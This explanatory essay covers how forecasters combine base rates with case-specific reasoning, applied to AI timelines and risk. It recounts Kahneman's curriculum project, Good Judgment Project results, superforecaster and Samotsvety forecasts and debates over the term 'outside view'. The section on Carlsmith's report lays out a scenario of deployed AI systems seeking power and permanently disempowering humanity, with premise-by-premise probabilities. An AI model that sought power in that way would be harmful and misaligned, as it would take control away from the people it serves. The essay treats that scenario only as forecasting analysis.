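# Combining inside and outside views when forecasting AI

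## What the two views are and how forecasters combine them

A forecaster who takes the inside view reasons from the details and causes of the case at hand, while one who takes the outside view sets those details aside and looks at how similar past cases turned out. Those past cases are the reference class, and the frequency of an outcome among them is the base rate. Psychologists drew the distinction in the 1970s while studying why people misjudge how long their own projects will take. Transport planners, business strategists, geopolitical forecasters and AI forecasters later adopted it.

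A forecaster might ask when AI will match people across most cognitive work, a milestone that many researchers call artificial general intelligence (AGI). An inside-view answer might start from computing budgets, test scores and the tasks at which current systems still fail, while an outside-view answer might start from how long other ambitious technologies took to arrive. The two answers can differ widely, in which case the forecaster needs a way to combine them.

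### The curriculum project

In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman assembled a team to write a textbook on judgment and decision making for Israeli high schools. After about a year the team had a detailed outline and a couple of chapters. As Kahneman recounts in *Beware the ‘inside view’*, he then asked each member to write down privately how long the team would need to submit a finished draft. The answers clustered around two years and ranged from one and a half to two and a half.

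Kahneman next asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curriculum development, how other teams had fared from the same stage. Fox answered that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken between seven and ten years. He also rated Kahneman's team as slightly below average in skills and resources. The team carried on anyway and finished the book eight years later. By then the ministry had lost its enthusiasm, and no school ever used the book.

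Fox's estimate had been in line with everyone else's. He knew the history of the other teams, but until Kahneman's question he had not connected it with the forecast. The team had extrapolated from its first chapters, which were the easiest, and had left no room for the divorces, illnesses and bureaucratic quarrels that later delayed it. Nobody could have named these in advance, and each was unlikely on its own, but a plan exposed to many unlikely mishaps will probably suffer at least one. If a plan faces ten independent mishaps, each with a 10% chance, the chance that at least one occurs is 65%.

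The eight years fell within Fox's range of seven to ten, but Kahneman calls that accuracy a fluke and says it is not evidence for the outside view. He argues more generally that a well-chosen reference class shows roughly where the answer lies, and so can reveal that an inside-view forecast is far off.

Kahneman and his collaborator Amos Tversky later called the two approaches "internal" and "external" in a 1977 report. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) used the present terms. It described the inside view as anchoring predictions on plans and scenarios, and blamed it for overly optimistic forecasts. A passage quoted in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* (Hanson, 2005) describes a forecaster who takes the outside view as treating the problem "as an instance of a broader category". Kahneman and Lovallo wanted forecasters to make the best use of both views, not to give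 up the inside view. They thought this would take deliberate effort, because ignoring what makes a case special can look irresponsible.

Dan Lovallo has since regretted the wording. In McKinsey's podcast *How to take the ‘outside view’*, he explained that people hear "outside view" and think of an outside party, when he and Kahneman meant statistical data. Some writers also use the two terms in a sense unrelated to reference classes. According to *Inside vs. outside view*, an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, they use "inside view" for what a person concludes alone and "outside view" for a conclusion that also takes other people's opinions into account.

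### Correcting an intuitive estimate

Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, which they also published as a paper in 1979, set out a procedure for combining the two kinds of information. The forecaster picks a reference class and works out its average and spread. Next comes an intuitive estimate from the details of the case. The forecaster then judges how well estimates of that kind predict outcomes, and moves the estimate toward the class average to match:

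forecast = class average + r × (intuitive estimate − class average)

Here r is the correlation between such estimates and what later happens. If r is 0, the estimates carry no information, so the forecast is the class average. If r is 1, they predict perfectly, so the forecast is the intuitive estimate.

Illustrative numbers close to the curriculum case show the size of the correction. Let the average completion time be 8 years, the team's estimate 2 years, and r 0.2. The forecast is 8 + 0.2 × (2 − 8), or 6.8 years. The team's optimism has taken a little over a year off the average. (The 8 years describe only teams that finished, so the 40% risk of never finishing needs a forecast of its own.)

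The size of the correction depends on r, which a forecaster can calculate if records of past predictions exist. If they don't, Kahneman and Tversky suggested asking how often the expert would correctly pick the higher of two cases. If that proportion is p, then 2p − 1 is a rough estimate of r. Their example was a publisher who expects a book to sell 12,000 copies in a category that averages 4,000, and who would rank pairs of manuscripts correctly 80% of the time. That makes r 0.6 and the corrected forecast 8,800 copies. By the same rule, an r of 0.2, as in the curriculum example, means the team would get 60% of such comparisons right, slightly better than chance.

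People rarely make this correction unprompted. An editor who finds a manuscript more impressive than 95% of its rivals tends to predict sales in the top 5%, as though quality alone determined sales. People also give ranges that are too narrow. When they were 98% sure that a range contained the true value, the value typically fell outside it more than 25% of the time. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) therefore describes the outside view as two corrections: the forecaster moves the best guess toward the class average and widens the range toward the spread of the class.

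Kahneman and Tversky anticipated an objection that applies to AI, which is that a forecaster who always pulls estimates toward the average will almost never predict an outcome beyond anything seen before. They agreed, but replied that a fallible forecaster can catch a few exceptional cases only by wrongly labelling many ordinary ones as exceptional, and that in most situations the harm from those errors outweighs the benefit. Flyvbjerg, an advocate of the method, also accepts that it may miss outcomes without precedent. Kahneman and Tversky also described some problems as essentially unique, with little or no relevant record to consult, such as predicting when an effective cure for leukemia would be found. They thought an expert had to rely on the details of the case for such problems. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky were already arguing on a mailing list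 in 2005 about whether AGI belongs in that group.

Kahneman and Tversky acknowledged in 1977 that the procedure had been tested little. Later work supports the general idea better than the exact formula. In one experiment described by Flyvbjerg, new college students expected on average to do better than 84% of their peers. A second group first had to state their own entrance scores and those of their peers, and their average expectation was 20% lower, though still too high. In transport, cost forecasts for rail projects had been off by an average of 44.7%, with no improvement in 70 years of data. None of the several hundred forecasts that Flyvbjerg and colleagues had reviewed used a reference class. The British government adopted the method for appraising large transport projects in 2004. All of this evidence concerns students and planners judging their own prospects, which people tend to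 do too optimistically. Someone forecasting AI from outside the laboratories may not share that bias.

### Base rate first, then adjustment

*Superforecasting* (2015), by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner, lists commandments for forecasters, the third of which is to strike the right balance between inside and outside views. The central question of this commandment is "How often do things of this sort happen in situations of this sort?" Good forecasters ask it even about events that look unique, such as the hunt for a particular terrorist, because they treat uniqueness as a matter of degree.

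Tetlock and Gardner's example is Larry Summers, the economist and former US Treasury secretary. When an employee told Summers how long a task would take, he doubled the number and moved to the next larger unit of time, so one hour became two days and two days became four weeks. The rule was partly a joke, but it took an outside view of employees' estimates. If one employee kept delivering on time, Summers would have had reason to bring in the inside view and shrink the correction for that person.

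The commandment gives no rule for finding the balance, but elsewhere the book is more definite about the order of work. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* summarises that order: the forecaster breaks the question into parts, takes the outside view of them, and only then adjusts, cautiously, for the details of the case. The outside view comes first because a forecaster who is going to stay too close to some starting point does better to start from the record of similar cases. Kahneman and Tversky had observed this error in planners, who usually add too little margin for delay when they start from their own schedule.

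For a yes-or-no question, forecasters make the adjustment in odds. A forecaster might ask whether any AI system will solve a new benchmark, a standard set of problems for testing AI systems, within a year. If AI systems solved 6 of 20 comparable benchmarks within a year, the base rate is 30% and the odds are 6 to 14, or 3:7.

The forecaster then uses the inside view to update the odds. Scores on the new benchmark jumped in its first month, and the forecaster judges that such a jump occurs for 80% of benchmarks that are solved within the year and 20% of those that are not. The jump is therefore four times as likely if this benchmark will be solved within the year, so the forecaster multiplies the prior odds of 3:7 by four to get 12:7, a probability of 12/19, or 63%. A more sceptical colleague who thinks the jump is only twice as likely gets 6:7, or 46%. They share a base rate and differ only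 on how strongly an early jump predicts that a benchmark will be solved.

The method fails if the forecaster counts the same evidence twice. Suppose the forecaster had kept only benchmarks whose scores jumped in the first month, reasonably, because these most resemble the new one. If the judgment about jumps is right, about 12 in 19 of those were solved within a year, so the starting odds are already about 12:7. Multiplying by four for the jump would then give 48:7, or 87%, even though the forecaster has learned nothing new. The mistake is harder to spot when the repeated evidence looks new, as when an expert is optimistic only because of the same scores.

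Some forecasters instead make one forecast from the base rate and another from the details, then take a weighted average. If the outside view gives 30% and the inside view gives 80%, equal weights produce 55%, and a weight of three quarters on the outside view produces 42.5%. The weights reflect how much the forecaster trusts each method, whereas the factor of four reflected the strength of a particular piece of evidence. Averaging is reasonable when the two forecasts rest on separate information and nobody can say how much more likely the evidence is under one outcome than the other. But averaging can also lead to double counting. Someone who reached 63% by the calculation above has already used the base rate, so averaging that 63% with 30% counts the base rate again and lowers the answer to 46.5%.

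Kahneman and Tversky's correction is also a weighted average, since 6.8 years is four fifths of 8 plus one fifth of 2, but its weight, r, should come from a record of how well similar estimates did. Publishers can build up such a record, but nobody has one for forecasts of AGI's arrival, so a forecaster who applies the formula there must pick r by judgment.

### The Good Judgment Project

The best evidence on whether these habits improve forecasts comes from a tournament that IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, ran from 2011 to 2015. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers online. They called the most accurate 2% of these volunteers "superforecasters".

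The project also ran an experiment that randomly assigned volunteers to either a training module of at most an hour or no training. Researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which averages the squared gap between a forecaster's probabilities and what happened, so lower is better. Trained forecasters scored better than untrained ones in all four years, by 10% or 11% in the first year, depending on the module, and by 12%, 6% and 7% in the next three.

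It is harder to tell how much of the gain came from the outside view. In the first year, the researchers tested two modules. One taught comparison classes (another name for reference classes) and base rates, along with averaging and the use of statistical models. The other taught people to question assumptions, identify causal drivers and imagine best and worst cases, which is closer to a disciplined inside view. The base-rate module improved scores by 10% and the scenario module by 11%, not a significant difference. The researchers merged the two modules in later years.

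More direct evidence comes from the fourth year, when trained forecasters could tick boxes to show which principles from their training they had used in a forecast. Kokotajlo (2019), in a longer post also titled *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, notes that only the use of comparison classes was significantly linked to better accuracy. Forecasts that cited them had an average score of 0.17 (lower is better), against 0.26 for the next-best principle and 0.49 for the explanations of untrained forecasters. The researchers adjusted these scores for question difficulty. But only 580 of more than 6,700 explanations cited a comparison class, and because forecasters chose when to cite one, better forecasters may simply have done so more often. The researchers also warned against concluding that the other principles had no effect.

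Kokotajlo also cites an older Tetlock tournament, from 1987 to 2003, in which simple extrapolations of the trend in each case beat every group of human experts. He counts this as evidence for the outside view. Trend extrapolation doesn't fit neatly under that label, because extending a single trend requires no reference class, and much of the direct evidence about AI consists of such trends.

Most of the questions in the IARPA tournament concerned geopolitics and resolved in more than a month but less than a year. The organisers also chose questions for which a reasonable probability was between 10% and 90%. Kokotajlo still expects the lessons to carry over to some extent, since people who did well on one kind of question tended to do well on others. Longer time horizons are a greater worry, because the accuracy of expert predictions in Tetlock's earlier research had declined toward chance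 by five years out, and many AGI forecasts extend further than that.

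## The case for starting from base rates: Good Judgment's superforecasters

Since 2022, several projects have asked superforecasters to make predictions about AI over much longer periods than the IARPA tournament covered. They have usually given later dates for AGI and lower risks of disaster than AI specialists have. The superforecasters base part of their case on how earlier predictions turned out.

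People have been predicting human-level machine intelligence for about 75 years. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* quotes a 2022 forecasting team that pointed to the "many optimistic predictions" made in that time. Another team cited the inventor Ray Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 as too optimistic. A new forecast of AGI within a decade resembles these earlier ones, so a forecaster who knows nothing else about it should expect it to be wrong.

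A detailed scenario can also feel more likely than it is. Each added step makes the story easier to picture but lowers the chance that all of it comes true. If a path to catastrophe has six steps, each 80% likely given the ones before, the chance of the whole path is about 26%.

The people who write about AI risk are also not a random sample. People who find the arguments convincing are more likely to work on the problem and write further arguments, while those who don't will often move on without publishing a rebuttal. A newcomer can therefore read dozens of good arguments for one side and few for the other. Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, discussed the gap between experts and superforecasters in a podcast interview, Rodriguez and Harris's *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024). He said that experts may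 be biased toward high estimates of risk, but that superforecasters may not know enough about the subject.

### The review of Carlsmith's report

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joe Carlsmith, a research analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, considered AI systems that can make plans, understand their own situation, and outperform the best humans at tasks that confer real power, such as research or persuasion. He split the path from such systems to existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, into six premises. Multiplying his probabilities for them gave about a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070.

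Open Philanthropy recommended a $231,000 contract for superforecasters to review the report. The contract was with Good Judgment, the company that grew out of Tetlock and Mellers's project. In September 2022, 21 superforecasters, ten of whom Good Judgment listed as AI experts, answered alone. Another 12 then joined, and the group challenged one another's views as a team before updating their answers a final time in spring 2023. The table compares their final medians with Carlsmith's original estimates. The estimate for each premise assumes that the premises above it hold.

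| Premise (by 2070) | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems is possible and affordable | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 58% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do great damage, say over $1 trillion | 65% | 25% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
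| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith on the first three premises. Their median estimates for those premises multiply to 42%, and his estimates multiply to 21%. For the last three premises, theirs multiply to 0.5% and his to 25%. They therefore disagreed more about what would happen after people deployed dangerous systems than about progress in AI.

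Base rates would produce this pattern. Companies often build technologies that promise large profits, but accidents costing a trillion dollars are rare, and no technology has ever permanently disempowered humanity. The lack of precedent supports a low probability of disempowerment, but a forecaster can't use it to choose between 5% and 0.05%.

Multiplying the superforecasters' six medians gives about 0.2%, while their median for the whole argument was 1%. Part of that gap may arise because a product of medians need not equal the median of the products. But forecasters who split a claim into many steps can also underestimate the probability of the whole claim. They may fail to assume, at each step, that the earlier ones have come true, or be reluctant to give any step a probability near 100%. Critics call this the multiple-stage fallacy, and the survey asked the reviewers about it. In the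 first round, one superforecaster gave the whole argument 15%, although that person's six answers multiply to 0.4%. Others in that round gave practically zero.

Good Judgment also asked its superforecasters about AGI, and their final median probabilities were 12% by 2043, 40% by 2070 and 60% by 2100. The FTX Future Fund, the charity that originally commissioned the project, used "AGI" at the time to mean roughly a world in which cheap AI systems can fully substitute for human labour. Carlsmith's first premise uses a different threshold, so giving it 80% can be consistent with giving AGI by 2070 only 40%, though he questioned whether the definitions justify so large a gap. Assuming AGI arrives by 2070, the superforecasters gave a 6% chance that loss of control over it would end humanity or drastically curtail its future by 2200.

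Carlsmith lowered his estimate only somewhat. The written arguments in the reviews had not persuaded him much, and he was unsure how far to defer to bare numbers from people whose record covers mainly short-range questions. He had already allowed for the fact that many thoughtful people put the risk lower than he did. He was especially reluctant to defer on the last premise, which he considered largely a matter of ethics. He had raised his own estimate to more than 10% in May 2022, so the disagreement was by then wider than the table shows.

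He did accept that if higher numbers from the superforecasters would have made him more confident, lower ones had to make him less so. How much less depended on how surprising the result was, and he thought he would have expected low numbers. He also noted that financial markets and academic economists were not expecting explosive growth from AI. Together with the superforecasters' numbers, this made him somewhat more sceptical of his inside view.

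Critics of such projects suspect that superforecasters give low numbers because they haven't engaged with the arguments. A later project by the institute tested this by bringing together 22 people, some sceptical about AI risk and others concerned. The sceptics put the risk of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.1%, and the concerned group put it at 25%. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the topic and came to understand each other's arguments, but that their numbers barely converged.

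Both groups gave roughly a 90% chance that AI would surpass human cognitive performance in at least 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. They also gave similar probabilities to a broad set of AI disasters over the next 1,000 years, 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned. Much of their dispute was about timing. That weakens the charge of ignorance, but it also means a low probability of disaster this century doesn't imply confidence that AI is safe.

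### Capability and economic growth

A forecaster can expect rapid progress in AI without expecting an equally rapid change in the economy. In a 2025 essay, the superforecaster Malcolm Murray gave a 60% chance that AI systems would have certain capabilities by the end of 2030, and a 10% chance that US economic growth would reach 19%.

Questions about AI capabilities and economic growth call for different base rates. AI systems have passed many tests that once looked difficult, so a forecaster can start a capability question from a fairly high frequency of success. The highest annual growth in the official US figures, which begin in 1929, was about 19%, in 1942, when the country was mobilising for war. A forecaster who starts from those figures needs strong evidence to predict growth that high again.

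Superforecasters in a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022 made a similar distinction. Hadshar reports that, in a survey after the tournament, their median forecast was 13% for AGI by 2070 but 3.8% for transformative AI, which the survey defined as the world economy growing by more than 15% in a year. The experts' medians were 25% and 16%.

The gap between the superforecasters' 13% for AGI by 2070 and their 3.8% for growth above 15% by then is hard to justify from the growth record alone. Together, the two forecasts imply that growth would still not have passed 15% in about 70% of the futures with AGI by 2070. The survey counted AGI as having arrived if cheap AI systems could fully substitute for human labour, or if AI had changed the world as profoundly as that would. No economy in the historical record had such systems, so past growth rates are weak evidence of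 what would happen with them. A forecaster can still defend the 3.8%, but only with inside-view reasons, such as slow adoption, regulation or shortages of energy and materials.

### The 2022 tournament and its scores

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and experts from June to October 2022. They wrote rationales, worked in teams and tried to persuade one another, with rewards for accuracy and for good explanations. One question was when the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a prominent writer on advanced AI, would affirm that AGI exists. The superforecasters' median probabilities were 1% by 2030, about 21% by 2050 and 75% by 2100, compared with 3%, 46% and 85% for all experts. In the later survey, superforecasters gave AGI only a 13% chance by 2070, which fits poorly with these answers. Hadshar describes forecasters' views as apparently inconsistent,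 and differences in wording may explain only part of the gap.

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, published that year, reports the results. Four of the resolved questions concerned tests of AI. Three of these tests were MATH, which consists of competition problems, MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice exams in many subjects, and QuALITY, which consists of questions about long passages of text. The fourth was the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students, where AI systems achieved a gold-medal performance in July 2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened.

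| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts on AI |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Every miss was in the same direction, and the superforecasters' misses were larger than the experts'. However, good forecasters will sometimes see a 2% event happen, and the four results are not independent, since faster progress in language models would raise all of them. By the odds rule for updating, the Olympiad result alone favours the experts' forecast over the superforecasters' by almost four to one, though the experts' forecast was also poor.

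On the other questions, the more cautious forecasts were more accurate. Both groups expected climate technology to advance much faster than it did, and the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed about 10,000 tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 320,000 from the superforecasters and 600,000 from the experts.

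Across all resolved questions, superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

Individual participants also failed to beat two mechanical rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that these combined forecasts beat the no-change rule, but none that they beat the trend rule.

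#### Did base rates cause the misses?

The team rationales that Hadshar collected concern AGI dates, computing power and AI risk, so they are only indirectly relevant to the Olympiad and benchmark forecasts. One team explained why its members disagreed about when advanced AI would arrive. Those who expected it within a decade were projecting from the impressive models of the previous year or two. In that team, at least, the base rate did push the other members' forecasts later, because they took "the long view" and gave more weight to the 75 years of missed predictions.

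Other arguments for late dates came from the inside view. Teams wrote that deep learning might have fundamental limits, that training data might run short and that a system good at one task might not generalise to others. One team combined the specifics of the advanced-AI question with a comparison to driverless cars, where the first 90% of the problem had taken about 10% of the work. It reasoned that the question, which required one system to pass four demanding tests, might have a similarly slow final stretch. Arguments like these could have led a forecaster to underestimate AI even without knowing about Kurzweil.

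Forecasters also had a more relevant record available. *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), by the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt, reports that an earlier group badly underestimated the first year's progress on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks. Steinhardt had published that finding in mid-2022, around the time the tournament was running. One tournament team also noted that machine learning had recently been reaching milestones faster than expected. Anyone who used recent benchmark forecasts as the reference class would have raised their estimates. The misses are therefore better evidence against applying the long history of AGI predictions to short-term benchmark questions than against base rates in general.

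The scores do little to settle the dispute over catastrophe, because the Forecasting Research Institute found no significant correlation between participants' short-range accuracy and their views on long-term risks.

### The superforecasters' 2026 forecasts

Starting from a base rate is defensible only if forecasters update their forecasts when evidence arrives, and superforecasters have done so on AI. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's answers from April and May 2026 and compares some of them with answers from the summer of 2025.

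The panel rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on the statistician Nate Silver's "Technological Richter Scale". Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards; level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity; and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Among people who answered in both 2025 and 2026, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89, while the experts' rose from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters moved about twice as far, closing roughly half the gap. The level they most often picked as the most likely outcome rose from 7 to 8.

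To count as AGI in the panel's question, a commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job, and cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. The median superforecaster gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the superforecasters' median year was 2047, three years earlier than the experts'.

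The 2047 date is conditional, so the superforecasters' answers imply roughly a 40% unconditional probability of AGI by then (half of 80%), not an even chance. In 2023, Good Judgment's superforecasters gave the same 40% to AGI by 2070. The definitions and the forecasters differ, so the 23-year gap is only a loose measure of how far opinion has shifted.

The panel also forecast time horizons measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that it completes at a stated success rate, in this case 80% on software tasks. When the survey opened on April 20, the longest was 1.5 hours. The superforecasters' median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.5 hours and the experts' was 3.4. On May 8, before the survey had closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos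 model, so most of the growth that both groups expected by December had come within three weeks.

The superforecasters' median date for an 8-hour horizon at 80% success was 2028, and the experts' was 2030. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) put the longest horizon of public models at 27 hours. That figure is for 50% success on a new set of harder tasks, so it can't be compared with the panel's forecasts. The paper also found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. If the 80% horizon kept that pace after May, it would have passed 8 hours around October 2026.

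## The case for letting direct evidence about AI lead: Samotsvety and the critics

Some forecasters with strong short-range records give the long history of missed AGI predictions much less weight than Good Judgment's superforecasters do. Samotsvety is a small team that began by competing together on a forecasting platform and later invited others with strong accuracy records, including a few superforecasters. Its record comes mostly from questions about geopolitics and technology that resolve within 12 months, so, like the superforecasters' record, it is only indirect evidence about how well the team can forecast AGI.

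### Samotsvety's two forecasts

In September 2022, eleven members of Samotsvety answered a set of questions about AI, some of which came from the FTX Foundation. The group reported a 32% chance of AGI within 20 years and a 73% chance by 2100. It combined the answers by dropping the highest and lowest and taking the geometric mean of the remaining odds. Individual answers to the 20-year question ranged from 10% to 70%.

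Eight members forecast again in January 2023. Samotsvety (2023) gave AGI a 31% chance by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100. Individual answers ranged from 20% to 40% for 2030, 44% to 75% for 2050 and 67% to 93% for 2100. On average, members expected the probability to reach 50% in 2041. The group's estimate of the chance of AGI by the early 2040s had risen from about a third to about a half in four months.

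Part of that rise may come from a new definition of AGI. In September, the team used the FTX charity's definition, which concerns AI's effect on the world. In January, AGI meant a system that could pass a demanding Turing test. In this test, judges do their best to unmask the AI, and its human competitor has better general knowledge than 95% of people and can consult experts. It isn't obvious which milestone would come first, because an AI system might transform the economy while judges could still tell that it wasn't human, or pass the test years before businesses reorganised around it. The team asked members to follow the spirit of the definition, which makes the effect of the change even harder to judge.

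Samotsvety explained that its members had had more time to think and had changed how they reasoned. Some still gave substantial weight to Laplace's law and semi-informative priors, which estimate the chance of AGI largely from how long people have tried without success. But the group had moved towards "more direct considerations". Members imagined AI progress year by year and asked how likely a slowdown or a war between China and Taiwan was. They thought that without a conflict over Taiwan, AGI by 2030 would be roughly 20% more likely, raising its probability from 31% to about 37%. They had also spent a lot of time using the latest AI systems.

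This kind of reasoning can account for things that a forecast based only on the historical record would miss. For example, a count of the years people have spent trying to build AGI doesn't reflect whether a war has cut off the supply of advanced chips. But the forecaster has to estimate the chance of war, its effect on AI and much else, usually without a record of how accurate such estimates are.

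### The gap with Good Judgment

Samotsvety's September forecast is the better one to compare with Good Judgment's, because both used the FTX charity's definition of AGI or something close to it. Samotsvety gave AGI a 32% chance by about late 2042, and Good Judgment's superforecasters gave it 12% by 2043. Those are odds of 8:17 and 3:22, so a superforecaster who started at 12% would need evidence about three and a half times as likely if AGI arrives by then as if it doesn't to reach Samotsvety's 32%.

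More recent news can't explain Samotsvety's higher number, since Good Judgment collected its final answers about half a year later. Recruitment may explain some of the difference. Samotsvety had found some members through social connections, which tilted the team towards the effective altruism movement, where many people worry about AI. The five members who had not been highly engaged in the movement before joining gave 26%, which is closer to Good Judgment's number but still more than double it. Five people are too few to show much, however. The same five put the chance of AGI by 2100 at 77%, slightly higher than the whole group did.

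The two groups don't clearly differ in their knowledge of AI either. About five Samotsvety forecasters had some expertise in AI, and Good Judgment listed nearly half of its first reviewers as AI experts. Both groups had studied Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI. Samotsvety discussed it section by section over several weeks, although members short of time may only have skimmed it.

The remaining explanation, that the groups gave different weights to base rates, is the most natural and the hardest to check. Samotsvety published no rationales with its 2022 forecasts because members lacked the time to write them, and its 2023 update describes the blend without giving weights. An outsider can't tell whether its members started with a higher base rate, gave the same base rate less weight or updated more on the same evidence. The team also warned that members who found AI important might have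 been more likely to take part.

The groups were even further apart on risk. Samotsvety put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 38%, assuming AGI arrives by 2070, with individual answers from 4% to 98%. Good Judgment's superforecasters gave 6% on a similar but somewhat narrower question.

In 2021, Samotsvety co-founder Eli Lifland had a median of about 2060 for transformative AI, which included a correction for the likelihood that people drawn to AI safety expect AGI too soon. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) records that he moved to about 2050 in July 2022, after he and other forecasters had badly underestimated progress on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks. Those errors led him to expect transformative AI sooner.

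### Kokotajlo's case against the term "outside view"

Daniel Kokotajlo's 2019 review of the Good Judgment research urged people to use the outside view far more than comes naturally. But in *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), he asked them to stop using the term. He listed from memory what people called an outside view in conversation. The list included reference classes, but also deferring to experts or markets, distrusting an idea because it sounds like science fiction, and calling an event unlikely because of an intuition. He guessed that only about 20% of uses involved a reference class. A well-known model of AI timelines by the researcher Ajeya Cotra was on both this list and his list of things people called inside views.

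Kokotajlo's main complaint was that these other habits gained undeserved credibility from being grouped with reference classes. The tournament research supports comparing a case with similar past cases, but not relying on a feeling that AGI sounds odd. He gave the example of a forecaster who moves a forecast later because they think the AI community leans towards early dates. That may be sensible, but the forecaster chooses the size of the correction by intuition and may ignore biases in the other direction. By this standard, the superforecasters' point about who writes on AI risk is not an outside view, while their point about 75 years of failed predictions is at least based on past cases.

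He also rejected the argument that nobody has seen AGI arrive, so forecasters must rely on the outside view. He replied that the outside view would work much better if people had watched AGI arrive many times.

Kokotajlo also criticized a common recipe in which a forecaster makes some outside-view forecasts, adds an inside-view forecast if they feel expert enough, and averages them with weights chosen by intuition. He said that this was neither Tetlock's advice nor the lesson of the tournaments, and admitted to having done it himself. A non-expert who spent about 40 hours on AI timelines in 2021 followed much the same recipe. The final forecast weighted an inside view at 20% and an outside view at 80%, and put the chance of transformative AI by 2050 at about 20%. The "outside view" was itself an average that included a semi-informative prior, expert surveys, and the personal forecasts of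 people known for expecting AGI early or late, including Kokotajlo. To correct for bias, the forecaster then shifted half of this outside view later by seven years, a number chosen by gut feeling.

Much of that 80% was therefore other people's inside views, nearly all from one community. The forecaster said so and called the weighting fairly arbitrary. Someone who knows little about AI may still be right to put only 20% on a personal model. But "80% outside view" is a misleading description, because the forecast didn't rest mainly on the record of similar cases.

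Readers who replied to Kokotajlo defended the distinction. One argued that misuse is a poor reason to give up a useful concept, since people also misuse words such as "truth" and "capitalism". The reader wanted people to pause and say which method they meant, but not to drop the term for good. Kokotajlo called that proposal very sensible but stood by his own. Another reader thought the methods within each list did have something in common, since those on the outside list involve looking for patterns and those on the inside list involve looking for mechanisms, but agreed that the label can make weak reasoning sound stronger than it is.

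### Whether to defer to superforecasters

By 2026 the argument had turned to how far people should trust superforecasters on AI. Some people who follow AI closely argued that superforecasters' views should hardly change anyone's mind. They thought it made sense to defer to people who have a good record in the exact field, who come from a discipline that reliably weeds out mistakes (as mathematics does), or whose arguments keep proving correct. Superforecasters earned their reputation mainly in geopolitics and then repeatedly underestimated progress on AI benchmarks. The critics had also found that superforecasters' arguments about AI often relied on the low base rate of extinction from new technology, and they thought direct arguments about superhuman AI could override that base rate.

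Others replied that forecasting AI's effects means predicting regulation and the speed of adoption as well as technical progress, and that nobody has a proven record in all of these. They accepted that the benchmark results should shift some trust towards the people who did better. How much is unclear, because predicting a test score is different from predicting a catastrophe.

Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped write the AI 2027 scenario discussed below, relies mainly on direct evidence but gives some weight to the outside view. In *My AI Opinions* (2026), he defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and gives it a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. His main evidence is the growth in METR's time horizons. The remaining 25% is for the possibility that he is fundamentally wrong, which includes what he calls the outside-view argument that some smart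 people expect AI to develop like a normal technology. He also prefers Lifland's later dates to Kokotajlo's, partly for what he calls "cowardly Outside View reasons".

In both places Alexander uses "outside view" to mean deference, a usage Kokotajlo had complained about. Deference gives him no answer on whether AI systems will turn out safe, because most specialists in the problem are on one side, most other AI experts and the general public are on the other, and he gives the two sides about equal weight.

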